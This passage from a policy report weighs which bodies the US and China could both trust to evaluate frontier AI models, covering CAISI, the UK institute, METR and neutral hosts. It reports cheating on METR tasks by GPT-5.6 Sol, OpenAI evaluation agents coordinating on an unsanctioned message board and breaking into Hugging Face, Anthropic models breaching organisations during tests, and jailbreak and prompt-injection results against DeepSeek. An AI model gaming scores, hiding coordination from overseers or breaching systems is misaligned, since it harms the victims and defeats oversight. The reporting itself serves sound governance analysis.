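All of these measures also depend on the host's continued cooperation. Between the military attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and early September, the IAEA received no accounting reports from Iran on any of its nuclear facilities and gained access to hardly any of them (IAEA, 2025). By the end of July, the agency was already telling Iran that a check on its highly enriched uranium was overdue (IAEA, 2026). The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of such uranium within a month.

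Even after a long absence, nuclear inspectors can detect missing uranium by comparing what remains with the known original mass. They can't detect copied model weights this way, because copying leaves the original file unchanged. An inspector who returned after three months and found the file in place would learn nothing about how many copies existed elsewhere.

Computation is the closest equivalent in AI to uranium, because inspectors can count chips and compare the work declared for them with the work they could have done. But the margin of error matters even more for computation. If inspectors could account for a year's work by 100,000 H100s to within 0.2%, as accurately as an operator accounts for uranium, the unexplained remainder could equal the work of 200 chips running all year. At the speed MIRI assumes, those chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, six times as many as the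 largest training run that MIRI's draft would allow.

The centrifuge compromise also relied on the fact that inspectors at Resende could weigh the uranium or follow a pipe without understanding the centrifuge. An AI inspector often has to understand the method to judge a safety case.

An inspector who understood a host's method could use it without breaking any rule that a court could enforce. Brazil feared that a glimpse of its centrifuges would help competitors, but those competitors would still have needed special materials, precise machine tools and years of practice to build the machines. A software engineer who learned an idea during an inspection might need only a few days to try it out, if her company already had the chips. If she learned that the host had spent a year on a method and given it up, she could also steer her next employer away from it without saying why.

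## Evaluators of today's AI and whether both sides could trust them

Government institutes, a few nonprofits and some commercial contractors test frontier AI models, usually at the developer's invitation. No international inspectorate examines these models, so if the United States and China wanted a neutral evaluator soon, they would have to choose one of these organizations or staff a new one from the same small pool of experts.

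### The American and British institutes

The US government's evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, which would buy about 320 H100s at the price MIRI gives if none of the money went to staff.

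CAISI began with voluntary access to companies' models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their major new models before and after release. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's secrets without authorisation, which gives American companies some reason to share them. A Chinese company would have much less reason to do so, because it would mainly worry about the US government itself.

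The US government became more forceful in 2026, when an executive order of 2 June created a "voluntary framework" for new models. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes it as a secret, de facto licensing system. The government has already got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The United States therefore has something like greenlighting at home. But it exempts open-weight models, including Chinese ones, and the government has not published the framework's rules, so Beijing cannot tell what an American approval means.

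Beijing would also find CAISI hard to accept because the Commerce Department told it in 2025 to assess American and "adversary" AI systems and to defend American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. CAISI may still measure AI systems accurately, but China would be unwise to let it decide which Chinese models may go ahead.

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department. It grew out of a taskforce that started with £100 million, more than ten times CAISI's funding for 2024. It is not a regulator, and companies give it access voluntarily. In late 2024, it worked with the American institute to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

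The United States could probably accept the British institute, since the two have worked together before. China would have good reason to object. Britain and the United States belong to the same intelligence-sharing alliance, so China would have to assume that anything it showed the British might reach the Americans.

### A network without China

Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) regret that the network left out China.

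The network has no power over companies. Its members share research and have tried testing the same model to see whether their results agree. Each institute has its own budget and agreements with developers, so a company that shows its weights to one does not have to show them to the rest.

China announced its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. It brings together existing institutions, such as Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. At first it mainly represented China in international discussions, while its members did the testing. The state funds or supervises most of these members, so Washington would object to the association for the same reason Beijing objects to CAISI.

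The Chinese government also legally requires companies to submit to checks, which neither CAISI nor the British institute could do at its founding. Since 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the public. These checks deal largely with what a model may say, including about the political system. They show that Beijing can make approval compulsory, but an American company would not want the same officials to judge whether its model was safe.

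### An American test of Chinese models

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so anyone can download and test them without its permission. In September 2025, CAISI ran three of them on its own servers and compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built the others with universities and other government agencies. DeepSeek revealed nothing beyond what it had already published, and CAISI did not have to show DeepSeek its private questions.

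The institute's parent body announced the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. One test used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safety training. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. In simulations, these agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

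CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of what it considered misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. It found that one American model matched DeepSeek's best on 13 benchmarks and cost 35% less on average.

Other laboratories could repeat the tests that used public questions, and a gap of 94% to 8% is unlikely to come from small differences in method. The government's presentation of the results harmed CAISI's claim to neutrality more than the tests did. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the evaluation showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, replied in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that CAISI had found no malicious code or backdoor and had presented ordinary weaknesses as a security threat.

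A Chinese official could accept every number and still reject the evaluation, because CAISI chose what to measure. It measured cost, which has nothing to do with safety, and its test for Chinese Communist Party narratives was bound to look political in Beijing. Both governments would need to agree on a shared evaluator's tests before anyone ran them.

China could not have done the same to the best American models, because their developers keep the weights secret. Almost all of China's models are open, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out. The United States can therefore examine most Chinese models after release without a treaty, while China would need American permission to look equally closely at GPT-5.6. An exchange of evaluations would require the American side to give up more secrecy, but it would let Washington examine Chinese models before their release, when somebody could still stop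 them.

### What METR could find out with a company's help

METR depends on donations, including about $17 million from a group of philanthropists in 2024. It has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It is therefore fairly independent of the companies financially, but less so in other ways. For its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text before publication.

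A serious incident in July 2026 gave METR a chance to examine more than a finished model. AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

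In August, METR published a *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behaviour and reasoning. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answers.

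Hugging Face could see an intruder on its servers, but not the message board, which was inside OpenAI. Anyone counting those messages, or reading what the agents wrote before they acted, would have needed OpenAI's records. Those records are much stronger evidence than METR could have obtained by questioning the model afterwards.

Hugging Face's own logs could confirm the part of the attack that reached its servers, but METR depended on OpenAI for the rest. The finding about motive is less certain than the counts, because a model's written reasoning may not show why it acted. Because the victim had already made the attack public when METR investigated, the case doesn't show that an outside evaluator would have discovered a similar attack that stayed secret. OpenAI itself took days to connect this one to its agents.

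Beijing would probably find METR more believable when it criticises an American company than when it clears one. The message-board findings embarrassed OpenAI, so China has little reason to suspect that METR invented them to help the American side. It would have more reason to doubt a report that an American model was safe, because METR is an American organisation with no formal duty to any other state, many of its staff know people at the companies, and the US government could press it to keep quiet.

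American officials could still use this kind of report in diplomacy. The Center for American Progress proposed that they open their talks with China by giving a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and taking questions. They could do this without showing China any model weights, but they would have to leave out details that could help someone repeat the attack.

### One model, three scores

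Even an evaluator that both sides fully trusted could produce an inconclusive result. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated by getting high scores without doing the tasks as intended.

METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. METR got the lowest figure by counting cheating as failure and the highest by giving the model credit for it. Both choices are defensible, because a model that cheats has not done the work, but it may have needed considerable skill to find the loophole and might have been able to do the task honestly.

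Suppose the United States and China had agreed to approve models with a time horizon below 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would pass by a wide margin on the first figure and fail by a wide margin on the third, which is about 24 times as high. Even if both governments accepted that METR was honest, had tested the right model and had done its arithmetic correctly, the American government would prefer to count cheating as failure and the Chinese government would prefer to count it as success. They would probably take the opposite positions when a Chinese model came up for approval.

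The governments could avoid some of this by agreeing on the scoring before the test, but they would also need a test hard enough to measure the model. METR had already warned in May that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and it did not regard its June figures as robust. Running the test in a sealed machine would not solve either problem, because the machine would sign any of the three scores.

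Testing can itself be dangerous. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Outside contractors had run these evaluations, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that malicious software from one model had run on 15 systems. Anthropic then halted outside cybersecurity evaluations while it improved its safeguards.

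The same accident would be far more serious in an international evaluation. If Chinese evaluators were testing an American model and the model broke into an American hospital's computer systems, the US government would have to decide whether this was an accident or an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thinks it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an incident was not deliberate. Any evaluator acceptable to both sides would need good tests, isolated networks and an agreed way to report an escape.

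### Evaluators inside American companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company in the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a company instead of testing its models from a distance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* that by early December OpenAI had announced it was allowing at least some form of embedded evaluators.

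Amodei went further on 30 November, in a second essay that proposed principles for a federal law. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes them. Companies would have to assess risks before each training run and before using a model internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed independent bodies would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and a regulator could forbid the release of a model that was too dangerous. Embedded evaluators would have the same access as employees, to see how well a company followed its safety rules.

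Employee-level access would let evaluators investigate things they had not known to ask about. But the arrangement's value to China would depend on whom the evaluators reported to.

In Anthropic's latest delay, for example, Amodei announced that the company had put off the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody can audit the pause, because no outsider saw the original date or will see when training starts. The critic still believes that the schedule changed in some way, because Anthropic had described a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences.

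An embedded evaluator could check the original schedule and watch the company's chips for signs of an early start. American regulators might accept the evaluator's word. Chinese officials would not know the evaluator and could not see the schedule, so they would have little more reason than before to believe in the pause. If the two countries agreed to pause together, each would probably want at least one evaluator of its own choosing inside the other's companies.

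Two other American arrangements rely on auditors. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord that no court can enforce. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Illinois has a stronger rule, a law that takes effect in January 2027 and requires independent audits of frontier models from January 2028.

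| Arrangement | Who examines the AI systems | Position in early December 2026 | Role of a rival state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts with access inside the company | Anthropic and OpenAI have made pledges, and OpenAI has announced a version | None |
| White House accord | External auditors | Six companies have signed | None |
| Illinois law | Independent auditors | Audits begin in January 2028 | None |
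| US–China dialogue | Nobody, since officials only exchange views and methods | The first round took place in September | Both governments take part |

Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster published a post setting two conditions for discussing AI. The first was to separate real security threats from competition. The second was that the United States should investigate its own companies and have third parties audit them before asking China to restrict its models.

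The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already met most of the second condition, and cites the Illinois law and investigations by state officials. This seems generous, because the Illinois audits are more than a year away, and American auditors reporting to American authorities would not give Beijing any way to check the results. The audits would be more useful as a trial of whether auditors can examine a frontier company thoroughly without leaking its methods. There should be some evidence on this by 2029, and both governments would want to see it before letting foreigners examine their companies.

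### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round in September. Bessent said beforehand he expected it to cover open-weight and closed-weight models, according to iFeng's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026).

On 25 September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Chinese government published nearly the same terms the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The main difference is that the American statement uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "AI". Neither statement mentions inspections, approvals or access to models.

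Chinese participants had more specific plans for the next round, due in November. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, listed three subjects in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two sides would discuss how to classify risks, including which count as major. They would decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and how to respond if a country failed to report. They would also bring more countries into the discussion.

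The American plans came closer to evaluation. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. If each side learned how the other tests for biological or cyber dangers, they might later agree on a shared test. But methods are much easier to share than results, and exchanging them would not require either side to let the other test its models.

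Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would check it. Trump also said that he and Xi favoured at least minimal safeguards. When a reporter asked what those would be, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

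The second round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government appears to have published any result from it by 3 December.

Commentators disagree about whether the dialogue should lead to approval. MacCarthy and Schonander want it to remain an exchange between technical experts, in which neither side changes its behaviour as a concession to the other. They would postpone limits on releases until the two governments have rebuilt some trust. Gilad Abiri argues in a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the next subject should be what developers have to do before they release a system.

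The modest approach has a good chance of surviving, because neither country can lose much by describing its tests. But it would not address the central problem of greenlighting, since a government can explain how it tests models without agreeing to let anyone else judge them. Abiri's subject, common duties for developers, is a sensible next step. Two governments could adopt the same duties and each enforce them at home, which would give them something definite to verify later.

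Chinese experts have shown some interest in common safety rules, but not in slowing AI development. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese research institute on AI strategy, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, wanted restrictions only on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that the experts supported safety cooperation with the United States. Aviation regulators approve new aircraft before they carry passengers, so Gong's comparison could support requiring approval for individual models, although he did not propose that foreigners grant it.

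### Singapore and other possible hosts

A third country could provide a building, guards and a legal system, and evaluators from both powers would test the models there. This requires much less trust than asking the host to judge the models, because the host would only have to secure the building and let both teams watch.

Singapore is the most obvious candidate. It has an AI safety institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, and belongs to the international network. In 2025, it brought together researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere to agree on priorities for safety research. The National University of Singapore helped organise the Hong Kong forum. Singapore's government has close relations with both powers and a strong interest in keeping them.

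Beijing might still worry about Singapore's military cooperation with the United States, and Washington about Singapore's trade with China. Singapore is small and depends on both, so it could also find it hard to resist pressure from either. These worries would matter less if Singapore only hosted the tests. If it had to cast the deciding vote, the losing side could threaten its trade or security, and Singapore might reasonably refuse the job.

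American law is a more immediate obstacle. In June 2026, the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. It later lifted the restriction on Fable 5, but in July it still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. These restrictions would have applied to an evaluator in Singapore. On 16 November, the Commerce Department also tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. A Singaporean laboratory might therefore need separate American permissions to receive an American model and to let a Chinese company test its model on American chips.

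Switzerland has a longer tradition of neutrality and hosted the first US–China government meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The meeting went badly, but not because of the location. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the Americans sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the discussion turned to politics and trade. A neutral site would have the same problem if each government sent people who could not examine the other's evidence.

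The European Union has more legal power than either country. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models on the European market and demand access to them. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce these rules, which apply to both American and Chinese developers. But the Commission cannot easily use these powers on a model that a company uses only internally or sells only outside the EU. The Trump administration has also objected strongly to European regulation of American technology companies, so it would be unlikely to let the Commission approve their training runs.

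### A network as judge

The treaty paper proposes giving AI safety institutes authority to pause development, which would change their network from a research group into a body that rules on whether development can continue. China would have to join for this to work, and it would immediately ask how the votes were divided. If it became the eleventh member, the United States and its treaty allies Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea would hold seven of the eleven votes. They could approve every American model and reject every Chinese one by simple majority.

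Requiring consent from both the United States and China would protect China, but would bring back the vetoes that a judge was supposed to replace. The two governments could instead each name one institute and let those two choose a third, as the parties to IAEA agreements do with arbitrators. The two institutes might struggle to find a third that China accepted and that knew how to test a frontier model, because so few experienced institutes are outside the American alliance system.

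The United States would probably object to any binding network. Trump said in Shenzhen that it opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. China has founded its own World AI Cooperation Organization, but an American government would be no more willing to take orders from it than China would be to take orders from the existing network. MacCarthy and Schonander think a wider forum should have no regulatory role.

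The institutes could start with something much smaller. In November 2024, members of the network practised by testing the same open model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and comparing their results. CAISI and a Chinese laboratory could do this with one American and one Chinese open model, using questions and scoring rules both approved beforehand. No company would have to reveal a secret, and each side could repeat the other's work on its own computers. If they got different scores, they could look for the cause together, which would be much harder with a model only one of them could access.
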